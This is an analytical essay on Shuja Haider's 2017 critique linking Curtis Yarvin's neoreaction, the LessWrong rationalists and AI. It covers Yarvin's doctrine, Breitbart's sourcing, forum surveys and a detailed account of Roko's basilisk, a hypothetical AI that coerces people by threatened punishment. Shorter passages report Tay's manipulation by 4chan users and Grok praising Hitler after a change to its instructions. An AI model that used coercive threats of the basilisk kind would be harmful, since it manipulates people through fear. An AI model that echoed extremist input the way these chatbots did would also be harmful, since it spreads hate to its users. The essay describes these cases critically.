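# Shuja Haider on Curtis Yarvin, Neoreaction and the Rationalists

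## The essay and its portrait of Curtis Yarvin

Neoreaction, often shortened to NRx, is an online political movement whose adherents reject democracy and equality and want a monarch or a chief executive to rule. It began in 2007 with the blog of Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer who wrote as Mencius Moldbug. The British philosopher Nick Land's essay series *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012) gave Yarvin's ideas a second name, which people now often use for the whole movement.

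In March 2017 the left-wing journal Viewpoint Magazine published Shuja Haider's *The Darkness at the End of the Tunnel* (2017), a long essay on neoreaction and artificial intelligence. Haider, a writer and musician living in Brooklyn, wrote it as criticism rather than reporting, and took his quotations from blogs, books and other journalists' articles. Donald Trump had been president for a little over two months. In February Politico had reported, citing an unnamed source, that Yarvin had a line of communication to the White House, but Yarvin denied it. Protesters had just forced a London gallery to close after it hosted neoreactionary speakers. Other writers on the left took up the subject in the same weeks, including the philosopher Yuk Hui, whose *On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries* (2017) traced the movement to discontent with globalization.

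Haider reaches Yarvin, who wrote about government, by way of LessWrong, a forum for people who want to reason better. Eliezer Yudkowsky launched it in February 2009. He had earlier co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of superintelligent AI. According to Arc, he started it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, when he still hoped to bring about such machines. In *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (2025), Watkins counts him among the people who supplied the AI industry with its ideas.

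### Yarvin's doctrine

Haider dates Yarvin's debut to April 22, 2007, when a blog called 2blowhards ran "A Formalist Manifesto". A week later Yarvin had his own blog, Unqualified Reservations. Haider quotes the manifesto's opening joke, in which Yarvin tinkers in his garage and decides to build an ideology, but says little about the ideology itself. Yarvin started from violence, which he ranked so far above poverty or global warming that he thought the rest "basically insignificant", a passage that the blog emptywheel quotes in *Introduction To Yarvin's Formalism*. As emptywheel explains, he treated violence as an engineering problem rather than a moral one. He argued that pacifism does not stop violence. He also rejected social justice, which he took to mean equal shares of everything, because nobody knows how to equalize the shares or keep them equal, and because someone must first take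 from those who have more. His own answer, which he called formalism, was to find out who actually controls what, write it down, and turn it into formal property, so that nobody gains by fighting over it.

Haider gets the emphasis wrong in his account of Yarvin's intellectual debts. He describes an ideology centred on reverence for Thomas Carlyle, the Victorian essayist who held that great men make history, with a more measured respect for the free-market economists Ludwig von Mises and Murray Rothbard. But Yarvin published his Carlyle essays in July 2009 and February 2010, according to the compilation *Moldbug on Carlyle*, and he titled the last of them "From Mises to Carlyle". His main political design was two years old by then. The historian Joshua Tait, whose chapter on Yarvin Matt McManus recommends in Commonweal, also puts Mises and Rothbard first, followed by Carlyle and the anti-democratic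 libertarian Hans-Hermann Hoppe. The correction strengthens Haider's case that neoreaction grew out of respectable market thinking, because it means Yarvin came to monarchism through economics rather than starting with Carlyle.

Yarvin set out the design in *Against political freedom* (2007), an August post on Unqualified Reservations where he renamed formalism "neocameralism". Haider explains the word as a tribute to Frederick William I of Prussia, but Yarvin credits the king's son, Frederick the Great, and admits that he picked the term mainly because a Google search for it found nothing. In neocameralism, a state is a business that owns a country. Its ownership is divided into tradable shares, each carrying one vote and a fixed fraction of the profit. Shareholders elect a board, which hires and fires the managers, and the residents are customers.

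Yarvin thinks that profit will make such a state govern well, because a government that breaks a promise to its residents frightens them, and its share price falls. His example is a state with a single tax, on real estate. Every owner declares a price for each property, pays tax on that price, and must sell to anyone who offers it. This keeps the declared prices accurate, since an owner who declares too much overpays and one who declares too little loses the property to a buyer. Revenue is then the tax rate times the total value of property. If a contract fixes the rate, the state can earn more only by raising the value, which Yarvin equates with making the place more pleasant to live in. But a state can also raise property values by expelling people whom buyers would rather not live beside, and nothing in the mechanism protects those people.

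Residents of this state have no vote. Yarvin separates personal freedom (to trade, to choose a home, to take what medicines one likes) from political freedom, the freedom to act to influence the government. He would keep the first and abolish the second. In his ideal state "there is no political freedom because there is no politics", so he argues that the rulers can let people say what they want. He considers fascism and communism malignant forms of democracy because, in his view, both began as parties that seized power in the people's name. Singapore and Dubai are his closest existing examples of the ideal state, though he calls neither a paradise.

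Haider traces the label "neo-reactionary" to the libertarian blogger Arnold Kling, who applied it to Moldbug in July 2010, and says that it then stuck. But Kling mentioned Moldbug only in passing in his post on Econlib (2010). He was discussing an essay by Angelo Codevilla about America's ruling class, and he used "neo-reactionary" for a range of conservative writing, from Jonah Goldberg's bestseller *Liberal Fascism* to Moldbug's "old blog posts". One belief he attributed to the group, and shared, was that American government had become less democratic, a complaint Yarvin could hardly make. Yarvin had already used the word for his own project in 2008.

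The Cathedral is Yarvin's name for the institutions that, as he sees it, tell the public what to think. Haider takes his definition from a glossary by the neoreactionary writer Michael Anissimov, which lists the universities, the media and the civil service. Yarvin's own short definition, quoted in Daily Kos' *Neoreactionarism When Gramsci met Ayn Rand* (2022), is "journalism plus academia". Anissimov's inclusion of the civil service has some basis in Yarvin's writing, since Yarvin was already warning in August 2007 that nominally neutral departments turn into parties. In both definitions, professors, reporters and officials enforce the same progressive beliefs without anyone giving orders. Yarvin uses a religious word because he regards progressivism as a descendant of Puritan Christianity that has dropped God but still polices dissent. Barba-Kay, in *High Priest of the Dark Enlightenment*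 (2025), adds that the name works as a taunt, since secular and educated people least want to hear that they belong to a church.

Haider describes the state as a company using Land's term "gov-corp", a society run by a chief executive, whose dissatisfied customers may take their business elsewhere. The term goes with the idea of exit, which Land borrowed from the political scientist Albert Hirschman. People with a grievance can use voice, which means taking part in politics to change their society, or exit, which means leaving it. Neoreactionaries want exit to replace voice entirely. Yarvin had already sketched such an arrangement in 2008, four years before Land's series, as "Patchwork", a world of small sovereign companies that compete for residents. Haider's summary is fair but incomplete, because it omits the shareholders and the board and so leaves nobody who can dismiss the ruler. In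 Yarvin's early texts, that power of dismissal separates a chief executive from a dictator. Even with it, the analogy is shaky. A critic points out in Compact's *The Fantasy of the CEO Monarch* that in a real company the corporation is sovereign, not the chief executive, and that it binds its chief executive more tightly than a democracy binds its leaders.

In the August 2007 post, Yarvin wrote that he was "neither a baboon nor a monarchist". Ten months later, in *OL9* (2008), he joked with his readers that they were now "openly conspiring to restore the Stuarts", and by 2010 he was calling himself a royalist. On how seriously Yarvin meant any of it, Haider says that he is "shitposting", internet slang for writing meant to derail a conversation. Haider thinks Yarvin's contrarian manner distracts both programmers and reporters from politics "more conventional than they appear".

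Eight years later, Barba-Kay took a similar view of Yarvin's style, finding irony essential to it because it makes refutation impossible. He too concludes that Yarvin's thought is conventional, though for a different reason. Behind the provocations he finds an ordinary faith that neutral, empirical truth could govern the world. Rosenberg (2026), in *Reactionary Bricolage*, instead sees real novelty in the way Yarvin combines anti-democratic social theory with a programmer's picture of society as a computing system. The tax registry and the share structure support Rosenberg's view, since a mere troll would not need such worked-out mechanisms.

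### The mainstream carried further

Haider's main thesis depends on that word "conventional". He writes that neoreaction "has only taken" its market and racial doctrines "to their extreme yet necessary conclusions", and he finds those doctrines in respectable places. Trump promised to run the country as he had run his company. Woodrow Wilson made the most explicit case for the gov-corp by an American politician in "The Study of Administration" (1887), and Friedrich Hayek, Mises and Milton Friedman made it a cornerstone of neoliberalism. On race, The New Republic published an extract in 1994 from *The Bell Curve*, in which Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray, by Haider's account, attributed the poverty of minorities to lower cognitive ability. Haider also cites a National Review article in which Kevin Williamson mentions Yarvin by name and writes that "dysfunctional, downscale communities"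 of poor whites "deserve to die".

These examples vary in strength. Wilson did argue that administration is a field of business, but he was writing about how officials should carry out laws made by elected representatives, and he wanted public opinion to keep watch over those officials. The New Republic printed its extract beside a set of critical replies. Haider places Williamson's article after Trump's election, but it appeared in March 2016, during the primaries, and Williamson was describing the communities, not the people in them, as deserving to die. Haider also reports that more than 100 population geneticists publicly rejected Nicholas Wade's 2014 book on race, which counts against the claim that the mainstream nurtures such ideas.

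The essay's historical argument has held up better than its examples. Quinn Slobodian's book *Hayek's Bastards* follows a line of free-market thinkers who turned to race after decolonization and the civil rights movement. Wingolog's *on hayek's bastards* (2026) summarizes the book as saying that they came to feel black citizens' entry into politics was perverting their project. Slobodian includes both Murray and Rothbard, and Rothbard was one of Yarvin's starting points. So there is a documented path from market economics to something like neoreaction.

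But it was only one of several possible paths, so "necessary" is too strong. A person can believe that markets reward merit without believing that merit is hereditary, that it varies by race, or that elections should end, and many libertarians don't accept those further premises. A writer at Econlib summarized Moldbug's proposal and then rejected it on market grounds, arguing that he had mistaken the result of a process for a virtue of the institution. Competition closes badly run firms, but nothing closes badly run countries in the same way.

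Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the best-known bloggers in the rationalist community (the movement around LessWrong and related blogs), disputes the picture on different grounds. He published a 30,000-word rebuttal of neoreaction in 2013 and, by his own count, wrote his retrospective, *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?*, ten years later, in about 2023. In it he calls the movement "stillborn", a few hundred people online who played at monarchy. In his account, neoreaction was elitist and held that the masses are easy prey for left-wing demagogues and need competent rulers, but the American right then chose a populist who ran against elites and experts. Young people who wanted an edgier conservatism joined the alt-right, the loose online far right that became widely known in 2016, and neoreaction lost its audience. Alexander is not neutral, since he complains that the movement's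 enemies took him for a sympathizer and harassed him for years, which gives him reason to want the subject closed.

If he is right, neoreaction was a dead end that Haider mistook for a vanguard. But that is hard to reconcile with Yarvin's career after 2023. In January 2025 he attended an inaugural gala in Washington, where Politico called him "an informal guest of honor". In May he debated the political philosopher Danielle Allen at the Harvard Faculty Club, and in November he spoke in São Paulo at the festival where the Free Brazil Movement announced its new party. Hui goes furthest, arguing in *On the Recurrence of Neoreactionaries* (2025) that the 2024 election brought the neoreactionaries into the White House through Vice President J. D. Vance. Rosenberg also writes of Yarvin's influence on powerful figures in the administration. Barba-Kay agrees that Yarvin is now "the toast of DC" but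 finds the evidence that officials are carrying out his program "scant and exaggerated".

The disagreement is smaller if we ask which version of Yarvin became prominent. In *Moldbug Sold Out* (2025), Alexander returns to Yarvin's early posts and finds three safeguards in them. The ruler must not come to power by election, because elections reward whoever most wants power. A board must be able to remove him, and weapons must fire only with coded authorization so that the army cannot side with him against the board. The state must also be one of many small ones, which people and capital are free to leave. The early Yarvin warned that without these safeguards, a right-wing populist would produce something like Hitler. Alexander draws sixteen tests of a genuine reactionary government from the posts and gives the Trump administration a score of zero.

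Yarvin still includes a board in his written proposals. In *Monarchism and fascism today*, published in his newsletter, its only power is to replace the chief executive. Ava Kofman's New Yorker profile, *Curtis Yarvin's Plot Against America*, reports that he dismissed Trump's second term as a "vibes coup" that falls short of what is needed. But the idea that spread was a strong executive without shareholders, so Alexander's verdict fits the doctrine but not Yarvin himself. Haider was also only partly right. He saw early that neoreaction and ordinary American politics could connect, but what connected them was an elected populist president, not the market philosophy where he had looked for the link.

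### The argument about AI

Haider is concerned that a small anti-democratic blog could influence artificial intelligence because its readers build the machines. He argues that programmers pass their values on to what they make, that Silicon Valley is moving to the right, and that its products will follow: "The further right Silicon Valley shifts, the more dangerous their machines will become."

His own examples support the first step less well than he thinks. On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that wrote like a teenage girl. It began with small talk, but by the afternoon, after users of the message board 4chan had manipulated it, it was posting Holocaust denials. Those views came from hostile strangers, and Microsoft, which had built Tay, shut it down after 16 hours.

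Haider's second case is ProPublica's study of software that predicts which defendants will offend again. The software wrongly marked black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white ones. This is a serious harm, but it concerns skewed predictions, and such a gap can arise without any political intent. Suppose police rearrest one group more often than another, and a given risk score means the same chance of rearrest in both. More people in the first group will then get high scores, usually including more of those who never reoffend. The report from which Haider draws his explanation also attributes the bias to the data.

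Haider has better examples elsewhere in the essay. Google's Deep Dream program found dogs and eyes in every picture because its builders had trained it on pets and faces. Their choice affected its output, though it wasn't a political choice. Haider also cites the researcher Heather Roff, who noticed that engineers gave a male body to SAFFiR, the US Navy's firefighting robot (Haider calls it a grenade launcher), while Apple gave Siri a woman's voice. Those designs did reflect their designers' assumptions, but the assumptions were common to the whole society and can be explained without neoreactionary programmers. In *The Danger of Smart Ideologies*, Bloom argues more generally that AI reproduces whatever ideology is dominant, above all the one that goes with capitalism. If Bloom is right, the private politics of one industry's staff would matter much less than Haider thinks.

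Haider's main evidence for Silicon Valley's rightward shift is a New York Times report that donations from its political action committees moved toward the Republicans in 2016. Such donations are a poor guide to the politics of the people who write the code. Alexander says Democrats outnumber Republicans ten to one among employees of technology companies. Haider conflates owners with builders when he calls the community that makes and operates the machines "openly totalitarian" and gives Thiel and Yarvin as examples.

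Later measurements of AI models do not show the drift Haider predicted. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans judge the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. Because the study measures perception, it cannot show whether the slant comes from the training text, the people who rate answers during training, the developers' own rules or some combination of these. A left-leaning workforce might even be passing its values on to the models, which would fit the first step of Haider's argument but lead to the opposite of the result he predicted.

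The episode that best fits his fear came in July 2025, though it came about differently. Elon Musk's company xAI had added a line to the standing instructions of its chatbot, Grok, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X, and the company deleted the line and apologized. xAI partly blamed extremist posts by users, which Grok had been echoing.

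## The claim that neoreaction grew out of LessWrong

Haider fears that neoreaction could influence AI through the people who build it. The closest connection he offers between neoreaction and those people is LessWrong, whose founder also co-founded an institute for AI safety. His evidence that neoreaction grew out of LessWrong begins with a single sentence from Breitbart, the right-wing news site that Steve Bannon ran before he joined Trump's 2016 campaign.

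Breitbart published "An Establishment Conservative's Guide to the Alt-Right", by Allum Bokhari and Milo Yiannopoulos, on March 29, 2016. Writing in Viewpoint Magazine a year later, Haider quotes its statement that neoreactionaries "appeared quite by accident, growing from debates on LessWrong.com". Haider himself claims less than this, saying that thought experiments had led some users of the forum "to dark places". He never says that Yudkowsky sympathized with them, and he quotes Yudkowsky as saying, "I am actively hostile to neoreaction."

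Haider also suggests connections by placing facts side by side. He mentions that Yudkowsky described LessWrong's project in Harper's as a "New Enlightenment", then calls the Dark Enlightenment "a distorted echo" of Yudkowsky's vision. He also notes that Kling called Yarvin a neo-reactionary in the same week that a user named Roko posted the forum's most notorious thought experiment. But Haider offers no evidence that Land had Yudkowsky's phrase in mind, or that Kling's timing was more than a coincidence.

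Haider doesn't say where Yudkowsky declared his hostility. LessWrong Wiki's *Criticisms of the rationalist movement* cites two places where he did so. One is a note he added to a LessWrong thread whose author had asked why Moldbug was so popular there. Yudkowsky answered that Moldbug wasn't, and accused journalists of pretending otherwise. The other is a Tumblr post that opens "This isn't going to work, but for the record". Haider's quotation probably comes from the Tumblr post, since the quoted words don't appear in the note.

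### How Breitbart wrote its guide

In October 2017, about six months after Haider's essay, leaked emails showed how Bokhari and Yiannopoulos had put the guide together. According to BuzzFeed News' *Here's How Breitbart and Milo Smuggled White Nationalism*, Yiannopoulos wrote to Yarvin on March 9, 2016, to ask whether he wanted anything included. He sent similar requests to a neo-Nazi hacker and to an editor at a white nationalist magazine, and all three answered at length. Yiannopoulos forwarded the answers to Bokhari, his deputy and frequent ghostwriter, and told him to include a bit of everything. Bokhari produced a 3,000-word draft in five days. Yarvin received the article for comment soon afterwards and again on March 27, two days before publication.

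So Yarvin had helped to shape the source that Haider used to explain where neoreaction came from. But none of the emails that BuzzFeed quotes about the guide concerns LessWrong, and they don't show who supplied the sentence. Yarvin may have suggested it, or Bokhari may have picked it up elsewhere, since he already knew the subject. Bokhari had defended Yarvin in Breitbart after a technology conference withdrew Yarvin's invitation. Haider reports this later in his essay, so he knew that one of the guide's two authors had taken Yarvin's side, though he couldn't have known about the emails.

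The sentence was already in dispute when Haider used it. On March 18, 2017, ten days before his essay appeared, James_Miller drew LessWrong's attention to the passage in *LW mentioned in influential 2016 Milo article on the Alt-Right* (2017). He urged other users to correct the record because future historians of the alt-right would certainly read it. Zack_M_Davis replied that the claim was historically inaccurate but that he was too busy to do the research. Viliam thought both sides had reason to repeat the claim, since being associated with people known for careful reasoning gives a fringe movement standing and lets its opponents treat the two groups as a single enemy.

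Breitbart also offered an explanation, which Haider doesn't quote. It said that LessWrong had urged members "to think like machines rather than humans" and to drop their concern for other people's feelings, and that heretics naturally emerged. One user replied that this was backwards, because neoreactionaries defend long-tested traditions, while the institutions they call the Cathedral try to plan society deliberately and rationally. The reply fits Yarvin's admiration for Carlyle, but it fits neocameralism poorly, because Yarvin designed that system from scratch.

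### The dates

Yarvin published his manifesto in April 2007, almost two years before LessWrong opened. Haider himself gives that date a few pages after the Breitbart quotation but doesn't note that the two conflict. *The Darkness Before the Right*, a 2015 survey in The Awl that Haider also mentions, describes Yarvin as the closest thing neoreaction has to a founder and credits him with several of its key terms. The doctrine therefore can't have come from debates on LessWrong.

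Yarvin did, however, comment on LessWrong's predecessor, Overcoming Bias, in its early days, as Yudkowsky acknowledged in his note. The group blog began in November 2006, with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main authors. According to the EA Forum, when Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, he used his Overcoming Bias posts as its first content. The texts that new LessWrong members were told to read had therefore first appeared on Overcoming Bias.

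Yarvin's taking part did not mean that he agreed with Yudkowsky or Hanson. A user in the thread that James_Miller started recalled that Yarvin got on badly with both men, and gave links. A second user argued that the first link, a post by Yarvin, anticipated something Yudkowsky later wrote about the limits of science. A third saw only a little overlap, and pointed out that one of the post's main arguments was that Bayesians are "on crack". Bayesians hold that people should revise their beliefs according to the rules of probability as evidence comes in, which is the core of what Yudkowsky taught.

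Yarvin was still critical of LessWrong in November 2013, when a commenter in the forum's *Open Thread, November 23-30, 2013* quoted his description of it as "a sort of Internet update of Robespierre's good old Cult of Reason". Yarvin wrote that wisdom has no formula and that believing it has one is the most ridiculous of all unwise beliefs. Some users joked about the insult, but one thought it "somewhat on target" because the forum had found no reliable way to teach good judgment.

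The dates fit Haider's claim better if the question is when Yarvin's readers became a movement. For five years they were mostly a blog audience. In TechCrunch's November 2013 article on neoreaction (carried on a discussion forum as *Rise of the Neo-Reactionaries*), the journalist Klint Finley reported "an explosion of interest since late 2012", although Yarvin and others had been writing for years. By late 2012 LessWrong was more than three years old, so it could have supplied many of the new recruits even if it supplied none of the ideas.

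### What the surveys can show

LessWrong's user surveys included questions about politics. In 2012, 30 of 1,195 respondents (2.5%) identified as reactionary or "Moldbuggian", according to Yudkowsky's note. In 2017, a user called Vaniver put the 2014 figure at 2%, and another user recalled 3% for one of the surveys. The differences are too small, and the labels too changeable, to show a trend.

These figures show that neoreaction was marginal on LessWrong, which is what rationalists usually cite them for. But they give the share of LessWrong users who were neoreactionaries, while Breitbart's claim depends on the share of neoreactionaries who had been LessWrong users. The two shares can differ greatly when one group is much larger than the other. Alexander puts the whole movement at a few hundred people. If it had 300 members, the 30 who answered the 2012 survey would be a tenth of them. If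 only one in five of the forum's neoreactionaries answered, there were 150 of them on LessWrong, half the movement, and they would still have been about 2.5% of the forum as long as other users answered at the same rate. A user in James_Miller's thread likewise noted that 2% is "compatible with a lot of neoreactionaries being lesswrongers".

Later surveys may also have missed people who became neoreactionaries on LessWrong and then left. Vaniver believed that the share of neoreactionaries had fallen because they had left for sites of their own. Discussion was also moving away from LessWrong around 2013, when Alexander started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, and Yudkowsky turned mainly to writing fiction.

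Even a large overlap wouldn't tell us which came first, because the surveys' totals don't show whether people read neoreactionary or rationalist writing first. Yudkowsky explains the overlap by saying that Yarvin brought some of his existing readers to Overcoming Bias, and that they later moved to LessWrong. On that account, they were neoreactionaries before they were rationalists. The best evidence on the order comes from a few people who described their own path.

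### Michael Anissimov and More Right

Haider names only one person who went from Yudkowsky's circle to neoreaction, Michael Anissimov, a former media director of MIRI. Haider reports that Anissimov left MIRI in 2013, opened a competing forum called More Right and started a publishing company. Haider describes him as a follower of the Italian fascist philosopher Julius Evola and quotes a description of one of his later books as "a white nationalist manifesto". The connection is real, since MIRI, an organisation central to the worry about superintelligent AI, had employed a man who became one of neoreaction's best-known writers.

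Haider is less reliable on why Anissimov left. He writes that Anissimov departed "given the hostile work environment", but cites no witness or document. The sentence directly follows Yudkowsky's remark about being "actively hostile", so it reads as a play on that word and may only be an inference from it. Yudkowsky's note can't support that inference. He mentions TechCrunch's reporter in it, so he wrote it in November 2013 at the earliest, and it concerns Yarvin's popularity on a forum, not conditions at MIRI. Anissimov may have left because of his politics or, equally, for some ordinary reason.

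More Right also had more than one founder, and it seems to have originated before his departure. A LessWrong user called Konkvistador had promoted it on the forum, and its founders described it as a group blog that grew out of correspondence among like-minded people in late 2012. They said they had begun by studying what cognitive science had found about the failings of human reasoning, and had ended by "reading serious 19th century gentlemen denouncing democracy". The first half of that sentence fairly describes LessWrong's subject, and the blog's name is a pun on the forum's. The founders were giving a firsthand account of the path that Haider describes, and his essay would have been stronger with their statement than with Breitbart's.

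Anissimov fits the path less well than his co-founders do. Ray Kurzweil quoted him in *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005, four years before LessWrong existed, so he was already known among transhumanists, people who hope to overcome ageing and other human limits through technology. Forum users discussing the question in *NRx vs Prog Assumptions* also thought of him as "the transhumanist neoreactionary". Whatever turned him against democracy, he did not first meet the idea of superintelligent machines on LessWrong.

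Haider tries to connect Anissimov's politics to his interest in technology by citing a remark Anissimov made to Gizmodo in 2015. Anissimov said that a powerful leader might use enhanced human intelligence to make himself unassailable. Haider comments that this may strike you differently depending on whether you want a monarchy. Anissimov was describing a possibility, and it is Haider who suggests he would welcome it. Haider gives no example of Anissimov's politics affecting MIRI's work, and a media director would have had little say over its research anyway.

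### Shared readers or a sympathetic hearing

Rationalists usually answer, as Zack_M_Davis did, that Yudkowsky and Yarvin both attract "a certain type of contrarian nerd". A few such people read both and carry links from one community to the other, but "the causality doesn't flow from us". Vaniver gave a similar account but conceded more. He thought LessWrong never held serious debates about neoreaction because it discouraged political discussion. Yet he knew neoreactionaries who had met there and started blogs together, and he thought training in spotting one's own biases had probably pushed some people toward the alt-right. He objected only to calling this the normal result.

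If people found each other on LessWrong, the site gave scattered readers of Yarvin's obscure blog a place to meet, which is more than sharing an audience with him. A commenter in *NRx vs Prog Assumptions* suggested that LessWrong might also have changed minds, because it primes its readers to suspect whatever most people believe and teaches them to work through hard questions in detail. Someone with those habits would be less likely than most people to stop reading a long, footnoted case against democracy, but might also be better at finding its flaws.

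The fullest case for the critics appeared nearly a year before Haider's essay and doesn't rely on Breitbart. In May 2016 the critic Elizabeth Sandifer was raising money for *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, a book that discusses Yudkowsky alongside Yarvin and Land. When rationalists complained that she was smearing them, she replied in Eruditorum Press' *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*. She stated without reservation that Yudkowsky was not a neoreactionary, and apologized in case she had ever implied he was. But she reported that, according to numerous former participants, a significant part of LessWrong had once been openly neoreactionary and a larger part had been willing to take such ideas seriously. She thought this was disproportionate compared with the rest of the world.

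"Disproportionate" is surely right, because if neoreaction had only a few hundred adherents worldwide, 2% or 3% of one forum is a very high concentration. "Significant" is harder to reconcile with the surveys, unless a small number of people wrote a great deal. Sandifer doesn't name most of her witnesses, but she refers readers to a podcast she made with David Gerard, the main author of the article on Roko's basilisk at RationalWiki, a site largely hostile to Yudkowsky.

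She also points to Alexander, who both gave neoreaction a hearing and rejected it. He wrote "Reactionary Philosophy in an Enormous, Planet-Sized Nutshell", which Sandifer considers one of the better sympathetic summaries of neoreaction, and then the Anti-Reactionary FAQ, his long rebuttal of 2013. By Yudkowsky's count, Alexander had the second-highest score on LessWrong, where users vote on each other's posts, so the most-read refutation of neoreaction came from one of the most respected people in the community. Sandifer complains that he got lost in details and missed the larger picture. He had also explained neoreaction clearly to people who would never have read Yarvin, including any who found the summary more persuasive than the rebuttal.

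The journalist Tom Chivers, who wrote a book about the rationalists called *The AI Does Not Hate You*, attributes the problem to their politeness. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Book Review* of it, white nationalists and misogynists who came to rationalist forums found people willing to argue with them politely, where most other sites would have banned them. So more of them came, and the rationalists' reputation suffered. LessWrong users treated More Right in much the same way. In the thread *More Right launched*, the well-known user Gwern criticized the reasoning in an essay on tribalism, as he might have with any other post, and called part of its argument "a giant non sequitur". Chivers's explanation doesn't require the forum to have converted anyone, but the rationalists did choose a policy that gave neoreactionaries an audience they could hardly find elsewhere.

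The dispute reached a much larger public in February 2021, when The New York Times published Cade Metz's article about Alexander and Slate Star Codex. Aaronson, in *A grand anticlimax* (2021), took its thesis to be that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. He accepted this in the sense that if you teach people to think for themselves, some of them will think bad things, but he judged the benefit worth the risk. Haider's sentence about "dark places" makes a similar point but reaches the opposite verdict. Aaronson's defence is too general to settle much, because it would apply equally to a philosophy department. It doesn't address the specific charge that neoreaction was unusually common among rationalists.

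Some rationalists now blame the association largely on how it was reported. *Reliable Sources*, an essay about Gerard's work as a Wikipedia editor, says he set out to link rationalism and neoreaction in the public mind, starting from a single passing sentence in TechCrunch. Viliam had predicted something like this in 2017, joking that Wikipedia would one day cite Breitbart's guide as a reliable source. A poorly supported claim can seem more credible as writers repeat it, and Haider's use of Breitbart is an example. But one reader who admired the essay's research still thought it understated the connection. An editor could exaggerate the importance of More Right, but in 2013, before the TechCrunch article appeared, its founders had already described how they moved from the psychology of bias to the case against democracy.

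## Roko's basilisk and Nick Land as a link between ideas

Haider also links LessWrong to neoreaction through an idea he thinks they share, that a prediction can create the future it describes. His example from LessWrong is Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help build it. The thought experiment is named after the legendary creature that kills anyone who looks at it, because merely hearing the argument supposedly puts you in danger. His neoreactionary example is the work of Nick Land.

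### What Roko wrote

Roko posted "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick" on July 23, 2010. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, he had written the day before about donors who wanted to give everything to safe AI without neglecting the people they loved. The new post offered them a solution, and the famous threat was only one part of the post.

The AI in Roko's post is benevolent. Yudkowsky had proposed that a superintelligence should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Such a machine would try to reduce the risk of human extinction. Roko suggested that it might have committed itself to punishing everyone who had known about that risk and had given less than their whole disposable income to reducing it. People who expected the punishment would give more, making the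 good AI more likely to come about. The most likely targets would be people who had worked out the argument. Those who had never considered it would be safe, since a threat cannot influence someone who is unaware of it. If one of the targets had died by then, the AI could punish a simulation of them, which is a threat only to people who regard a perfect copy of themselves as themselves. Roko called all this "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

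Roko's way out was to buy a lottery ticket and firmly commit to giving away the winnings. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky accepts, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so the donor would win in at least one. Roko thought this would count as paying in full. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing it, Roko answered "sure".

A machine that already exists has no obvious reason to punish anyone for the past. Roko found one in Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, which Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* explains through the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, he gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice causes,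 recommends it. Two players who follow that advice get $1 each. But suppose the other player is an exact copy of you. You will both choose alike, so the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each, and you should cooperate. Yudkowsky proposed his theory to get this answer. An agent that follows it chooses as if it were also settling the choice of every accurate copy or model of itself. The players need no contact, so they could live centuries apart.

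Roko turned this cooperation into blackmail. If people today can accurately model a future AI, an AI that would punish them for not donating gets more donations than one that wouldn't. A timeless reasoner might carry out the threat for that reason. Under causal decision theory the threat is empty, because future torture cannot cause past donations.

Haider admits he is simplifying, but two of his details are wrong. He says the post will seem silly to anyone who doesn't understand "Bayesian decision theory". That theory combines the Bayesian way of revising beliefs with the advice to choose the action with the best expected result. It can explain why someone would worry about an unlikely threat, but it gives the machine no reason to punish anyone, and followers of causal and timeless decision theory can both use it.

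Haider also gives the AI "a survival instinct that it will apply retroactively". He is right that it would want to exist sooner, but in Roko's post its motive is to save lives. Roko's point was that a benevolent machine might be cruel for good reasons. Haider's selfish version looks much more like the machine he later finds in Land.

Haider also leaves out Roko's conclusion. In his version, anyone who hears the argument must devote their life to building the machine. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a later post on LessWrong, points out that Roko was arguing against building it. In the original discussion, David Gerard told Roko that threats of torture would lead a mob to storm the institute, not bring in money. Roko replied that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks", and that the designers should choose a goal that ruled out such threats.

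### Yudkowsky's reply

Haider writes that Yudkowsky responded by "aggressively debunking Roko's mathematics". The reply was aggressive (it began "Listen to me very closely, you idiot"), but it contained no mathematics. Yudkowsky argued that a distant blackmailer has a motive to carry out its threat only if the victim thinks about it in sufficient detail, so people should avoid thinking about it in that much detail. He said they should accept bargains that benefit both sides and ignore all blackmail. He also doubted that anyone foolish enough to try thinking in such detail knew enough to succeed.

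Haider's version is more fatalistic. He writes that Roko gave the AI the idea, because it will find his post in its archives, and that readers are now "forced to choose" between slave labour and torment. But Yudkowsky worried about what a victim might work out rather than what a machine might later read, and he thought a victim could refuse.

Within four hours Yudkowsky had deleted the post and the discussion, and he banned the topic for more than five years. Haider reports "panic, outrage, and 'terrible nightmares'" among LessWrong's rationalists. Roko used the phrase "terrible nightmares" to describe one anonymous person at Yudkowsky's institute who had been worrying about the idea before the post appeared. The post did cause some distress. In his deletion notice, Yudkowsky mentioned psychological damage to "at least some readers", and Roko later wished he had never come across the ideas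 behind his post. But most users who commented rejected the argument, and Gwern reported that only a few ever took it very seriously.

In 2014 Yudkowsky explained that he had never believed Roko's scenario. He wrote that an AI would rather have people believe a threat than spend resources carrying it out, and that nobody alive had the knowledge needed to be blackmailed in this way. He had been shocked that Roko would publish an idea he thought was harmful. This doesn't fully excuse Yudkowsky, since he also conceded that the whole class of similar scenarios had struck him as potentially dangerous. The ban made the basilisk famous and kept LessWrong users from explaining what they thought of it.

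### Nick Land and hyperstition

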